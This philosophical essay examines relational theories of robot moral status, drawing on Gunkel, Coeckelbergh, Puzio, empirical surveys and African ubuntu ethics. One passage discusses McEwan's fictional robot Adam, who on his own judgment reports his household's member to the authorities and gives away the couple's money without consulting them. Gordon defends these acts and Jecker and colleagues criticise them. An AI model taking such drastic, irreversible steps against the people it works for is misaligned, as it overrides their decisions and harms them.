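This is a good reply to the argument about one man and his pencils. But Müller also imagines a whole society of pencil-worshippers. He thinks outsiders should treat its pencils and customs with respect, but need not conclude that pencils have moral status. He also says we should not conclude that red-haired women lack moral status because some society thinks so. If a society's beliefs are enough to give something moral status, it is hard to see why they would not also be enough to remove it.

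To see what a relational theorist could say about this, suppose that everyone in a town except its red-haired women agrees that red-haired women do not count morally. The town's laws, religion and everyday speech reflect this. A visitor is appalled and wants to tell the townspeople that they are wrong.

Saying that moral status is a social fact will not help her, because the exclusion of the women is also a social fact, and a more stable exclusion harms them more.

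Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also quote Robert Scott, a writer on rhetoric, who took relativism to mean that people must establish standards cooperatively and keep renewing them. The visitor could point out that the town set its standards without the women's cooperation. But the townspeople see no difference between that and not consulting their horses. She would have to explain why the women were entitled to a say, which the town denies.

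Another reply appeals to ethical pluralism, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh take from Charles Ess. On this view, cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently. The view works well for customs such as ways of showing respect for the dead. If one shared norm is that every human being counts, the town has broken it, and the visitor can say so. But then this norm settles the women's status, whatever relations the townspeople have with them. Barrow, following the philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas, doubts that Gunkel can be a pluralist, because pluralists usually accept several basic moral values, while Gunkel rejects any fixed criteria that come before relations. Mosakas also complains that Gunkel supports his pluralism with little more than citations.

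Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also draw on the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who recommends respecting the viewpoints of people in different positions of power. This improves the visitor's case, because the women count in their relations with one another, so not all relations in the town exclude them. However, the visitor still needs a reason to prefer the women's perspective to the majority's.

Levinas would give her the strongest reply. The women's faces make a claim on the townspeople, who are wrong to ignore it no matter how many of them agree. Most of us would want to say this. But it makes the women's status independent of the social facts, so Gunkel's argument from the face and Coeckelbergh's argument from social facts seem to lead to opposite verdicts on the same town. Their joint chapter does not resolve this conflict.

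The visitor might do better to argue that the exclusion does not fit how the town otherwise treats these women. If the townspeople marry them, leave children in their care and put them on trial for theft, they already treat them as people who can be relied on and can answer for what they do. This criticism is relational and needs no list of properties, but it works only if the town is inconsistent. If the townspeople kept the women locked away and never dealt with them as people, their treatment of the women would be worse but more consistent.

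Relativism would also be awkward for anyone who wants to extend moral status to robots because, as Müller points out, a relativist cannot criticise someone who replies that robots have no moral status "for me".

### Choosing between a robot and a recruit

Barrow thinks that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach would not tell us what to do even if it could avoid relativism. One of his examples is Boomer, a military robot. The soldiers who worked with Boomer gave it a funeral and two medals, but people who knew nothing of its exploits might see only one of many identical machines. His other example is Jibo, a robot marketed as something between a thing and a member of the family. Barrow asks on what grounds a relational theorist could condemn a stranger who mistreats Jibo but has no connection to it or its family. Coeckelbergh's broad sense of "relation" partly answers this, because a stranger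 from the same society shares the customs that give Jibo its place.

The properties approach gives less guidance than Barrow suggests. He says that if a being has moral status we should treat it accordingly, and if it does not, we need not. But someone who uses sentience as the test must still find out whether fish are sentient, and even if they are, knowing that fish and anglers both count does not tell her whether to ban angling. Müller accepts that we have no proper scientific test for consciousness, but he thinks we can make progress by studying behaviour and inner structure, and that asking ourselves how we have decided to respond is no substitute for this.

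Barrow's other point, that relationships can conflict, is more serious. Suppose Boomer is still in service, and an officer has to send either Boomer or a new recruit down a road that may be mined. Boomer has saved several members of the unit, while the recruit arrived this morning and nobody has learned her name. The officer should obviously send Boomer. A defender of the properties approach can say this is because the recruit can suffer and wants to live, while Boomer presumably feels and wants nothing. If the officer considered only the unit's relationships, he might well send the recruit.

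A relational theorist would reply that this takes too narrow a view of the recruit's relations, because she has a family somewhere and belongs to a society in which every human being has a recognised place. That is probably true, but the officer's decision should not depend on it. If she were an orphan from a society that valued its robots more than its recruits, the officer should still send Boomer.

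The problem extends beyond battlefields. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) describes work by the legal scholar Kamil Mamak on how people who care about robots might come into conflict with the law, which typically puts human welfare first.

To get the right answer about the recruit, a relational theorist needs some way to rank relations. Barrow and Mosakas think this leads to a dilemma. Without a ranking principle, we get "bogged down in a sea of relative judgements", in Mosakas's phrase, but any such principle would be a fixed criterion of the sort that Gunkel rejects. Accepting a criterion would surely be better. One candidate is to give most weight to whoever stands to lose most. But what someone can lose depends on what they are like, so this criterion would bring properties back in.

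### Testing how people respond to machines

The relational approach is a theory of who ought to count morally, but it also includes claims about psychology that researchers can test. If people's interactions with a machine shape what they think of its moral status, changing those interactions should change what they think.

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tried this with an image-generating program. They first asked 45 people to guess whether a human artist or an AI program had made each of a series of images. The program had made all of them. The researchers kept the ten images that divided opinion most evenly.

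In the first experiment, 140 people priced each image between $0 and $10,000. They also rated the program's "agency" (abilities such as intelligence) and "experience" (feelings such as happiness). One group gave these ratings before seeing the images and the other gave them afterwards. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| What participants rated | Before seeing the images | After pricing the images |
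|---|---|---|
| Agency | 1.97 | 1.74 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ability to create art | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| Ability to experience art | 0.88 | 1.29 |

The differences in agency and experience were not statistically significant. The differences in the two artistic abilities were marginal and disappeared when the researchers controlled for how highly each person had priced the images.

The order of the tasks had a clearer effect on the prices. People who had first answered questions about the program's mind valued the images at $2,149 on average, and the others at $3,244. Lima and colleagues suggest that thinking about the program's lack of a mind made people value its work less. If so, beliefs about the program's properties influenced how people related to it, as Sætra would expect. But the researchers did not find the same effect in their second experiment, so it needs more testing.

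That experiment, with 263 people, was about Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a machine can have *indirect* moral standing because people value it. Participants priced the images and then saw how others had supposedly priced them. Some saw typical prices from the first experiment, while others saw prices three times as high or a third as high. Participants also answered questions such as whether the program deserved protection, could have rights, or was more than just a tool. The average answer was 1.17 out of 4, and it did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw inflated prices did not think more of the program, and they rated its agency lower (1.31) than people who had rated it before seeing any images (1.86).

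This is weak evidence against the relational approach. Pricing ten pictures hardly amounts to forming a relationship, and Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their task may not have captured the kind of social interaction that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh have in mind. They also sized the first experiment to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Researchers would learn more by asking care home residents about Paro before they meet it and again after a year.

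Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, used robots that were easier to imagine meeting. She surveyed 442 people, roughly representative of the United States population. Each watched a video of a robot that looked human, one that looked like a spider, or a stationary one with a single eye. All three robots were called Ray and gave the same speech in the same voice. Participants then wrote short stories in which a human treated Ray in a particular way, such as with care, unfairness or loyalty, and Banks looked for common themes.

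One person imagined giving Ray a squirt of oil, as one might give a dog a treat. In another story, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four, and the hostess asks whether they mean three. People who mistreated Ray often insulted it as a machine or told it that it was not real, while people who treated it well often acknowledged it as a kind of person. Banks suggests that Ray's perceived status may depend on whether people uphold the boundary between humans and machines or play it down. This fits Gunkel's idea that calling something a machine is already a way of treating it.

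But the study does not show that the participants believed anyone could wrong Ray. Banks asked them to imagine a human treating Ray well or badly, and excluded answers that rejected the premise completely. People can imagine an object being treated badly without believing that it can be wronged. We also can't tell from her analysis which of the three robots people thought mattered most, because she combined the answers for all three to look for general patterns.

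Other researchers have surveyed people about rights more directly. Maartje de Graaf and her co-authors found that people's attitudes to robot rights depended largely on what they believed robots could think and feel, now or in future. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter asked adults in the United States to suppose that sentient AI existed, and only about a third were likely to support legal personhood and standing for it. Together, the two surveys, which Gerdes and colleagues summarise, suggest that ordinary people think properties are relevant but that most do not consider sentience enough, at least for legal purposes.

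De Graaf's result seems to support the properties approach, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could reply that people cite properties to justify attitudes they already have, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which came first. The title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* suggests that treating a robot well can lead people to see a mind in it, as the relational approach would predict. The paper's introduction also mentions earlier studies suggesting that seeing a mind in a robot is relevant to how people treat it, so the influence may well go both ways.

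A defender of the properties approach would say that these findings cannot settle who ought to count, just as the village's indifference did not settle whether the dog in the shed mattered. The findings could still be useful, for example in predicting whether people would obey a law against abusing robots.

On the strong version of Coeckelbergh's view, moral status just is a social fact, so we could find out who has moral status in a society by studying well enough what its people say and do. Müller regards this as one of the view's absurd consequences. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call for more empirical research on how people "actually construct moral status", but they presumably would not accept that we could settle whether the town's red-haired women have moral status by surveying the town.

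## What does the eco-relational approach change?

Most of the debate so far takes human beings for granted. Defenders of the properties approach ask whether robots have what humans have, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask how humans respond to robots. Both approaches seem to assume that humans already have a working mind and a capacity to act before they encounter any robot. Puzio thinks this is a mistake, and that correcting it changes how we should think about people as well as robots.

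Puzio set out her view in a 2024 article and restated it that year in two short replies to critics. In *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, Puzio (2024) explains that "eco" refers to the entire house we live in and share with animals and robots, and does not mainly mean "good for the environment". This helps explain how Gellers could call an "eco-relational" approach insufficiently ecological, though he grants in *Not Ecological Enough* that it improves our understanding of how morally significant properties work in experience.

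### The argument in steps

Puzio wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, without first assuming another theory such as care ethics or deep ecology. She therefore starts from properties that robot ethicists already care about. Her two replies and Jecker's summary of the original article suggest an argument like this:

1. Robot ethics often bases concepts such as agency, autonomy and responsibility on properties such as consciousness, sentience and intelligence.
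2. These properties exist only in contexts, bodies and actions.
3. Those contexts, bodies and actions involve non-humans.
4. So human properties and actions are bound up with non-humans.
5. So agency, autonomy and responsibility must include relations with non-humans from the beginning.

A woman who knits well probably couldn't explain everything she does. Much of her skill is in her hands, and she can't exercise it without needles and wool. If we describe her intelligence as something inside her head that she applies to the wool, we leave out a good deal of it.

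Jecker calls this view "extremely relational" because even the properties meant as an alternative to relations turn out to be relational.

Puzio objects that robot ethicists treat robots as separate entities with which we form relationships only in a secondary step. They would see the care home resident as already a complete person when she meets a robot seal and becomes attached to it, and would then discuss the attachment. Puzio thinks the resident was never separate from non-humans in this way. The seal joins her glasses, her garden and the dog she grew up with, which have already shaped what she notices and what she can do.

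### Was the earlier approach so shallow?

In *Towards an Eco-Relational Approach*, Puzio (2024) calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's approach "modestly" relational. In her reply to Gellers, she says their work on animals and robots leaves relationality at a shallow level.

This is not entirely fair to Coeckelbergh. In the section "Towards a social-relational approach" of his 2010 article on robot rights, he already describes humans and robots as "relational entities" whose identity depends on their relations with others. He says that we do not remain the same individuals if we live with intelligent robots. He adds that his theory of moral consideration must be connected with a relational theory of identity and, ultimately, a relational account of what exists. He also called his approach "non-Cartesian" in the subtitle of his 2013 article on the moral standing of machines.

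Two differences remain. The first is what relations are supposed to explain. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe properties as "products of extrinsic social interactions". If an owner calls her dog clever, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would look at how living with the dog led her to say so. Puzio would look at the cleverness itself, which depends on the dog's nose and legs and on the streets it knows.

The other difference is that Coeckelbergh's 2010 proposal dealt mainly with robots as possible moral patients, because it was about moral consideration, while Puzio's argument is mostly about agents. She focuses especially on what it takes for a human to act, choose or be responsible for something, and she could be right about this even if no robot is a moral patient.

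### Does needing a body make a property relational?

Step 1 is roughly right but overstated. Puzio says robot ethics attributes the relevant properties only to humans, but many defenders of the properties approach attribute sentience to dogs and pigs. Her claim is better supported for agency. According to *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?*, writers on reasoning machines commonly agree that the standard account of agency requires a capacity for intentional action. On that account, a robot that merely executes an algorithm, without choice or intention, is not an agent.

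Step 2 is more important. Puzio supports it with the work of Thomas Fuchs, a philosopher and psychiatrist, who argues that perception, movement, conscious experience and emotion always depend on the brain, body and environment interacting. Jecker finds this promising and adds an example from robotics. Some machines model the shape of their own bodies and alter them in response to damage, so they become "brainy" by interacting with the world instead of starting with a finished brain.

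Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that the properties are relational in the sense the argument needs. A man's height depends on what he ate as a child, but being six feet tall is not a relation between him and that food. Being a brother is a relation, because it consists in having a sibling. To reach step 4 in any interesting sense, Puzio needs consciousness, sentience and intelligence to be more like being a brother than like being tall.

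Fuchs would say that these properties are relational, since he thinks brain, body and environment form an inseparable unity. This is plausible for knitting and for speaking a language, which nobody could do without other speakers. It is less plausible for pain. The stray dog in the locked shed needs air, nerves and a body to feel anything, but its broken leg would hurt just as much in a different shed. The answer may therefore vary by property. Jecker suggests working out which properties are relational and to what extent, an idea Puzio calls intriguing.

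Even if pain turned out to be relational, the relation would be between the dog and its own body and surroundings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh instead mean the relation between an entity and others who may or may not treat it as mattering. A defender of the properties approach could accept everything Fuchs says and amend the argument so that P is *embodied* sentience. The dog would still have moral status whether or not anyone knew about it.

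Emphasizing embodiment may also make it harder to include some machines. Puzio welcomes this emphasis as a correction to the idea that intelligence is disembodied, focused on the brain and a matter of following algorithmic rules. But that idea is part of why people are tempted to call computer programs intelligent. If intelligence requires a body that moves around and makes mistakes, a robot dog might one day qualify, but a chatbot would have a weaker claim than people might infer from its conversation.

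Step 3 is easy to accept, mainly because "non-humans" covers so much. A farmer in 1300 depended on oxen, wheat and the bacteria in her gut, and had never seen a robot. Step 3 therefore shows that human life involves non-humans of some kind, but whether it involves robots, and how deeply, depends on how people live. At present one could make a better case that human life involves glasses or telephones than that it involves robot seals.

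### An experience that is mine

Jecker raises a different problem for step 2. Even if consciousness, sentience and intelligence are all relational, some other, non-relational property might make someone a person. She suggests pre-reflective self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as the subject of one's experiences that is present before one thinks about oneself.

Dan Zahavi, a philosopher on whom Jecker relies, holds that there is always something it is like to have an experience *for the one who has it*. For example, a man absorbed in a piece of music may not be thinking about himself, but he doesn't need to work out afterwards whose experience it was. Zahavi thinks this is true even of shared feelings. If two friends rejoice together at a wedding, there may be something it is like for *them*, but each is also aware of their own joy.

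Puzio replies that the idea has already met considerable opposition from other researchers. She also thinks it highly speculative to assume a form of consciousness that emerges independently of others, because humans have existed in relation to other humans and the world around them from the beginning.

This reply is about where self-consciousness comes from, while Jecker's point is about what it is like to have it. A child may be able to feel embarrassed only because she grew up among other people, but her embarrassment is still her own and not her mother's. So Zahavi's claim could be true even if no human being had ever become conscious alone.

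Puzio might do better to argue that this kind of awareness is itself embodied. The man hears the music from a particular seat, with the violins on his left. If self-consciousness always involves a sense of being somewhere in a body, then it too involves contexts and bodies. But this would make it relational only in the sense that the dog's pain is, and would not show that anybody else shares in it.

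Jecker's example therefore seems to refute the claim that *every* property that might ground personhood is relational. It is a weaker objection to Puzio's conclusion in step 5, because Puzio could accept that some part of my mental life is mine alone and still hold that non-humans are involved when I get to work, pay my bills or look after a relative.

### The "pure human"

Puzio holds that humans and non-humans are co-constitutive, which Jecker explains as meaning that the identity of each consists partly in the identity of the other. Lenders and borrowers are a simple example, because nobody can be one unless somebody is the other.

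Jecker finds this disruptive because it challenges the common worry that machines will replace humans, or that relationships with machines will replace better ones between humans. If non-humans are part of what humans are, she argues, there is no "pure" human for a machine to replace, and no relationship between two pure humans.

Puzio rejects the idea of a pure human, and the similar idea of a fixed human nature, because other people and non-human things raise, shape and sustain all of us, and we need bacteria, insects, food and plants to live. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. In earlier work, Puzio argued that they and their critics both base their claims about what humans should become on a "human nature" that neither side can convincingly define.

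She is right that nobody is pure in this sense. But a person can need something to live without it being part of their identity. A diver needs her oxygen tank, but it isn't part of who she is. The examples also tend to show only one side shaping the other. A fisherman would be a different sort of man if he had never gone to sea, whereas the cod would be much the same without him. Dogs are a better example of co-constitution, since people bred them to live with humans, and many people have built their lives around them. A robot seal depends on humans for everything, including its purpose, while most residents would be recognisably the same people without it.

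Co-constitution thus seems to come in degrees and to be lopsided. This would not trouble Puzio much, but it means that we can learn little about any particular robot from the general claim.

Jecker's worry about replacement is probably exaggerated too. One can object to replacing people with machines without believing that people are purely human. If a care home introduces a robot seal and a resident's daughter stops visiting, the resident has lost her daughter's company, and pointing out that the daughter's body is full of bacteria does not address that loss.

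Jecker also notes that, on Puzio's view, concerns about humans merging with machines would already apply today, though people usually place them in a transhumanist future. Puzio denies that being fundamentally connected with technology amounts to transhumanism. She thinks recognising the connection helps to counter a fear of technology common in Western societies, including the fear of a superintelligence that becomes a powerful entity separate from us. She recommends replacing this fear with Haraway's idea of kinship with non-humans.

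Kinship with machines is not obviously a reason to fear them less, since some of the bacteria that live inside us can kill us. How much we should fear a machine depends on what it is likely to do, and depending on it for everything could make it more dangerous. Puzio's better point is that someone who sees technology only as a saviour or an enemy will overlook how it is already changing them.

### Differences that remain

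Puzio insists that a person, a dog and a robot remain different even if everything is connected with everything else. She uses Haraway's figure of the cyborg to show how technology blurs the boundaries between humans, animals and machines, but she does not want to dissolve them all. She applies the philosopher Glen Mazis's phrase for an entity's "own way of being" to humans and non-humans alike. Jecker objects that this leaves a jumble, and Puzio answers with the title of a book by Haraway, *Staying with the Trouble*.

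Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, similarly recommends that ethicists stop relying on analogies with humans and understand AI systems and robots on their own terms, including their strengths and limitations. This would help with the robot seal, because we could ask what it does for the people who use it and where it fails them, instead of whether it is more like a baby or a toaster.

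But describing a robot's own way of being requires saying what the robot is like. A dog gets tired, fears fireworks and would rather be outside, while a robot dog runs down its battery and returns to its charger. These are differences in properties, even if the properties depend on bodies and surroundings, and they appear to matter to how we should treat each one. Puzio sees this difficulty and asks how we can decide how to interact with different entities once the distinctions between them become fluid, but she leaves the question open.

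### Acting together

Puzio's argument most changes how we think about action. In a hybrid action, a human and a non-human act together. Robot-assisted surgery is one example, and home care offers less dramatic ones. *Living with a robot at home*, a study of assistive robots, concluded that the robots did not function as passive tools. Their capabilities depended on users, caregivers, infrastructure and how organisations arranged the care.

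Suppose a robot reminds an old man to take his pills at eight each morning. This works only if his daughter has entered the times, the internet connection is working, and he tolerates the reminders. The remembering is, more or less, something the whole arrangement does, rather than the man or the robot alone, and it would stop if any part failed.

Puzio's approach suggests asking which arrangement best allows the man to run his own life, since he has always relied on something, such as a wife, a calendar or a box with the days of the week on it. A more familiar view of autonomy would count him as more independent when he remembered the pills himself. On Puzio's approach, if the company withdraws the robot, he loses part of an ability he had as well as a gadget. Puzio points out that Frauenberger, who works on human–computer interaction, draws a similar lesson for design. Frauenberger holds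 that designers produce "configurations" of people and technology, and should consider how to design meaningful relations within them.

This supports step 5 if the step means only that an account of agency or autonomy must describe how non-humans make human action possible. Puzio also speaks of "non-human agency", which suggests the stronger claim that non-humans are themselves agents. That claim needs further argument, because something can be necessary for an action without performing it, as a bicycle is for cycling.

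A guide dog is a more promising partner. If a blind woman tells her well-trained dog to go forward and the dog sees a car coming, it refuses. They cross the road together, and the dog contributes a judgement that the woman could not have made, so it seems natural to say that the dog acts.

The pill robot lies somewhere between the bicycle and the guide dog. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* describes a relational approach that treats agency as something participants achieve through interaction. But this doesn't help to place the robot, because the cyclist and the bicycle also interact. We would presumably explain why the dog is an agent and the bicycle is not by saying that the dog can see the car, understand the command and hold back. So even with Step 5, we still need to ask what each partner can do.

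Jecker worries about what shared agency would mean for legal responsibility, but the distinction matters even when nobody has been harmed. If the old man's daughter wants to thank someone for his improved health, the robot is probably the wrong choice.

### From entanglement to moral status

Nothing in the five steps mentions moral status. Jecker discusses Puzio's view as an account of personhood, but Puzio says that her article is not about personhood. Anyone who wants to use her argument to show that we can wrong a robot has to add something like this:

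1. Humans are entangled with robots in how they exist, perceive and act.
2. If humans are entangled with something in this way, it has moral status.
3. So robots have moral status.

Puzio does not state the second premise, and in this form it is surely false. Humans are entangled with tapeworms, motorways and household mould. Some of these may have moral status, but it would be surprising if they all had it merely because we are entangled with them.

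One could restrict the premise to the right kind of relation. Puzio agrees that this work remains to be done. She notes that on some understandings anything counts as a relationship, and says we must investigate which relationships are normatively valuable. She also asks whether we can derive special protection for non-humans, or for our relationships with them, from such considerations. She mentions existing attempts to classify relationships, including Brian Earp and his co-authors' study of how social relationships shape people's judgements of moral wrongness, but says they need further development.

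*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) explains why this gap is especially serious for machines. People are often mistaken in how they relate morally to others, and social AI makes such mistakes more likely. If we cannot take these relations at face value, we need further grounds for deciding which of them support moral status. The depth of a relation does not supply those grounds. A chatbot that has become part of how a lonely man thinks and plans his day is more deeply entangled with him than a robot seal he strokes on Sundays, but it may also be misleading him more.

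Another option is to restrict moral status to things that can fare well or badly. Pasandi and Pasandi describe an argument by Moosavi that machine learning does not bring AI any closer to having "a good of one's own". If moral status requires such a good, a robot could take part in many hybrid actions and still lack moral status. But having a good of one's own seems to be another property, so Puzio would have to show that it too exists only in relations.

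Even if we assume nothing about machines' moral status, entanglement can strengthen our *indirect* reasons to treat them well. If someone smashes a woman's prosthetic leg while she is wearing it, calling this property damage seems to miss most of what is wrong with it. The leg is part of how she walks, so the attack is closer to an assault on her. Something similar might be true, to a lesser degree, of the old man's pill robot. Puzio's account of the human agent helps to explain this, but the person wronged is still the woman or the old man.

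### Safdari's enactive version

Like Puzio, Safdari calls Coeckelbergh's relationalism superficial, and in 2025 proposed a deeper, enactive form of it. Enactivists think the mind is something a creature does in dealing with its surroundings, not a set of pictures or rules inside its head. They would agree with Puzio about the knitter.

In *Toward an expansion of an enactive ethics*, Giovanna Colombetti and Steve Torrance apply this idea to ethics. They argue that a situation's ethical character arises at least partly from meanings that emerge between the people in it, so we cannot always work it out by assessing each person's actions and adding up the results. For example, two colleagues may get into the habit of interrupting each other until neither can say anything difficult, although neither intended this. They recommend giving less emphasis to individual autonomy and responsibility, much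 as Puzio wants to rethink both concepts.

An enactive approach of this kind covers only participants who respond to each other, whereas Puzio's also includes the wheat and the bacteria in the house. This narrower scope may be an advantage for a theory of moral status, since requiring interaction rather than entanglement excludes the motorway.

It is harder to say whether the enactive approach leaves out the robot. Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that people can form relations of trust with robots and AI systems, and that the main arguments against this fail. "Otheroid" suggests something that resembles an other, which recalls the space Coeckelbergh left between "mere machine" and "other". But trust, like affection, can be misplaced. When a resident strokes her robot seal and it wriggles, something happens between them, but an enactivist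 still has to explain whether the seal takes part in the exchange or only prompts the resident to carry one on by herself.

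## What do African, Japanese and Indigenous relational traditions say about robots?

Gunkel, Coeckelbergh and Puzio rely heavily on European and American thinkers such as Levinas, Wittgenstein and Haraway. Philosophers elsewhere have often started from communities rather than individuals, and some authors now apply these philosophers' ideas to robots. "Relational" covers several tests for moral status, and a robot could pass one and fail another.

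Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) hold that people confer moral status according to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". A robot seal can pass this test without being good at anything, as long as people relate to it in the right way. Jecker and two philosophers at the University of Ghana, Caesar Atuire and Martin Ajei, ask more of a robot, requiring it to be good at living with people.

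### Becoming a person

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, draw on ubuntu, an African idea often translated as "humanness". A well-known saying expresses it as "a person is a person through other persons". Jecker and colleagues take this to mean that people become who they are by living with others, and that they ought to live with others well.

They use "person" for a being with high moral standing, which often includes a right to life. A human being is not automatically a person in this sense. The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti thought people become persons gradually, as they take their place in society. Kwame Gyekye explained that when Akan speakers in Ghana say a man "is a person", they mean he has good character.

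On the view that Jecker and her co-authors defend, there are two conditions for being a person:

1. The being communes with others, meaning that it takes part in relationships with people and becomes part of their community.
2. It has pro-social virtues, such as loyalty, generosity and friendliness.

Each condition is necessary, and the two together are sufficient. Sentience is not on the list.

Jecker and her co-authors test this on robots from two novels. They count Klara, from Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, as a person. Klara is a solar-powered "artificial friend" to Josie, a girl with a serious illness. She is loyal to Josie and becomes close to her family.

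Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is clever and, according to the character who invented him, sentient. He lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda, and discovers that Miranda lied in court to convict the man who raped her closest friend. He reports her, and she goes to prison. He also gives away the money he has earned for the couple, who had hoped to adopt a small boy. Charlie hits him with a hammer. Utilitarians would count Adam as a person because he can suffer, and Kantians would because he can reason about morality. Jecker and her co-authors do not, because he never became part of the family and did not show it loyalty or mercy.

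A robot does not have to pass for human or be brilliant to qualify as a person. Klara could have been a person with far less intelligence, as long as she kept her social skills. But a robot that helped people commit terrible crimes would not qualify, however well it got on with them.

The care home resident's robot seal would presumably fail too. She cherishes it, but it is not generous or loyal to her. Jecker and colleagues also mention the Bulsa people's view that beings become worthy of respect when a human has a relationship with them. On that view, the seal might still deserve some respect. This is much closer to Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's test, and it is just as hard to say which relationships count.

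### Can a robot be kind?

One objection is that Klara may behave compassionately without feeling compassion. Jecker and colleagues reply that we do not understand even human consciousness well, and that many African philosophers do not require consciousness for personhood. They point out that some African communities recognise duties to ancestors, who are not sentient, as long as the ancestors remain connected with the community.

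A tradition can recognise duties to beings that feel nothing now, as duties to ancestors show. But ancestors were once people with wishes about what would happen after their deaths, so keeping a promise to a dead grandmother may be a way of respecting what she wanted while alive. A robot that has never felt or wanted anything has no past wishes to respect.

The objection is also difficult because the two conditions are partly about what a robot is like. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose theory is similar, distinguishes beings that can only receive friendly treatment from those that can also give it. To give it, a being must think of itself as part of a "we", sympathise with others and act for their sake. If Klara must feel real sympathy, we have to ask what is going on inside her, as the properties approach does. If sympathetic behaviour is enough, the account looks rather like Danaher's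 view that we should go by how a robot consistently behaves. Jecker and her co-authors lean towards behaviour, citing the argument, from work on robotic caregivers, that expressive behaviour can create a caring environment whatever the carer feels.

Another difficulty is that "he is a person" sounds like praise. If Gyekye is right about what it means, calling Klara a person might only mean that she is admirable, which would not settle whether anyone can wrong her. *Afro-communitarianism and the category mistake charge* (Mbatha, 2025) discusses a related charge, that philosophers who define persons by community and moral achievement have confused two kinds of thing. Gyekye himself held that we owe certain conduct even to a human being who is not a person, so at least some of what we owe human beings does not have to be earned.

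### Gordon's objections

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon thought the ubuntu account was a step backwards, but not because it was too favourable to robots. In a note to *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (Gordon, 2022), he says he is inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to moral and legal personhood, though perhaps only in the distant future. *Two Steps Forward* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) answers three objections he raised.

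Jecker and her co-authors say that intelligence matters morally when it serves social life, but doesn't by itself make anyone a person. Gordon's first objection is that intelligence in a machine isn't confined to one domain, because it improves how the whole machine works. They accept this but deny that it affects their claim, and they seem to be right. A doctor and a torturer may both know a lot about anatomy, and we can value the knowledge for how the doctor uses it. Jecker and her co-authors add that a chess computer can be highly intelligent without being a person. This is true but doesn't help much with Adam, who has feelings and moral beliefs as well as intelligence.

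The second objection is about the meaning of "pro-social". Gordon thinks Adam did the right thing, because lying is wrong, and that his family suffered only because they failed to understand his reasons. Gordon concludes that if ubuntu implies that Adam is not a person, something is deeply wrong with ubuntu. Jecker and colleagues reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty, and that Adam deliberately ruined his family and hurt an innocent child without first talking it over with them. They also strengthen Miranda's case by saying that the man killed her friend, although in their earlier article the friend killed herself after the rape.

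Adam may well have acted badly, but it is less clear that he should lose his standing for it. A nurse who reports her colleagues for mistreating patients may lose every friend she has on the ward, yet a good account of pro-social behaviour should still count her report in her favour. One could say that she serves the wider community, but Adam might say the same, since he gave the money to charity.

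Jecker and her co-authors have a better argument, that Adam could not form close ties with anyone, but the novel doesn't clearly support it. As they mention in their first article, Charlie and Miranda later agree that Adam cared for them in his own way.

### Why should humans come first?

Gordon's third objection concerns cases where someone can save either a human or a robot, but not both. Jecker and colleagues think that both humans and robots should save the human, other things being equal. They hold this even for "Klara-Q+", an imaginary robot that relates to people better than any human could. But they would save Klara instead of people such as Hitler and Slobodan Milošević.

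Gordon thinks it is arbitrary to make an exception for these men but not for killers with fewer victims. He wonders whether the authors would judge African warlords as harshly. He also asks why a human should take priority over a robot that relates to others equally well, since that choice seems to depend only on species.

Jecker and colleagues say they would judge the warlords Charles Taylor and Joseph Kony in the same way. They would save Klara because, in their view, she is a person and people who commit genocide are not. In other cases they would choose humans because we are human, which they say connects us with other humans in morally significant ways. Aliens with no relation to humans might reasonably choose differently.

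This last answer makes human priority a special reason, like a parent's reason to favour their own child. It may be a good reason, but it does not show that robots have lower moral status, which would have to give the aliens a reason too. It also fails to explain why *robots* should save humans first. In their first article, the authors considered the idea that humans have special relations with their own kind, but looked for a better justification because this one seemed to allow robots to favour other robots. They appealed instead to the human standpoint from which we judge who is a person, but a robot might have a standpoint of its own.

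Jecker and her co-authors' reason for saving Klara rather than Hitler gives the wrong answer in a more ordinary case. Suppose a firefighter can carry either Klara or a newborn baby out of a burning house. The baby has not yet been loyal or generous to anyone, so on Menkiti's view she has hardly begun to become a person, while Klara already is one. The firefighter should still save the baby. Jecker and her co-authors would surely agree, but they would have to appeal to our connection with the baby, not to personhood.

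Jecker and Atuire have since written a book on personhood, arguing that African ideas can explain why all human beings have full and equal moral status from birth to death. Metz (2025), in *Jecker and Atuire's African reflections on being a person*, welcomes the book as a non-Western contribution. If the book's argument succeeds, the baby's standing does not depend on what she achieves, which raises the question of why Klara's should.

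### The web of life

In 2014 the philosopher Kevin Behrens defended a very different African view. He argued against the common assumption that African thought is human-centred. On his view, something counts morally because it is part of the web of life. The web includes people, animals and plants, groups of living things, and natural things that are not alive, such as rivers.

A tree in a remote forest passes this test, though it has never communed with anybody and could not be called friendly. Klara passes the test of communing, but she is not a living thing, a group of living things or a natural object. She gets her energy from the sun, much as a tree does, and her makers presumably got her metals from the ground. That isn't enough to make her part of the web of life, because a solar-powered calculator would then be part of it too.

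The two views need not contradict each other. Jecker and her co-authors ask who is a *person*, while Behrens asks what counts morally at all. Someone could hold that being part of the web of life is sufficient for moral status and that Klara has moral status for another reason. The views conflict only if belonging to the web is necessary for moral status.

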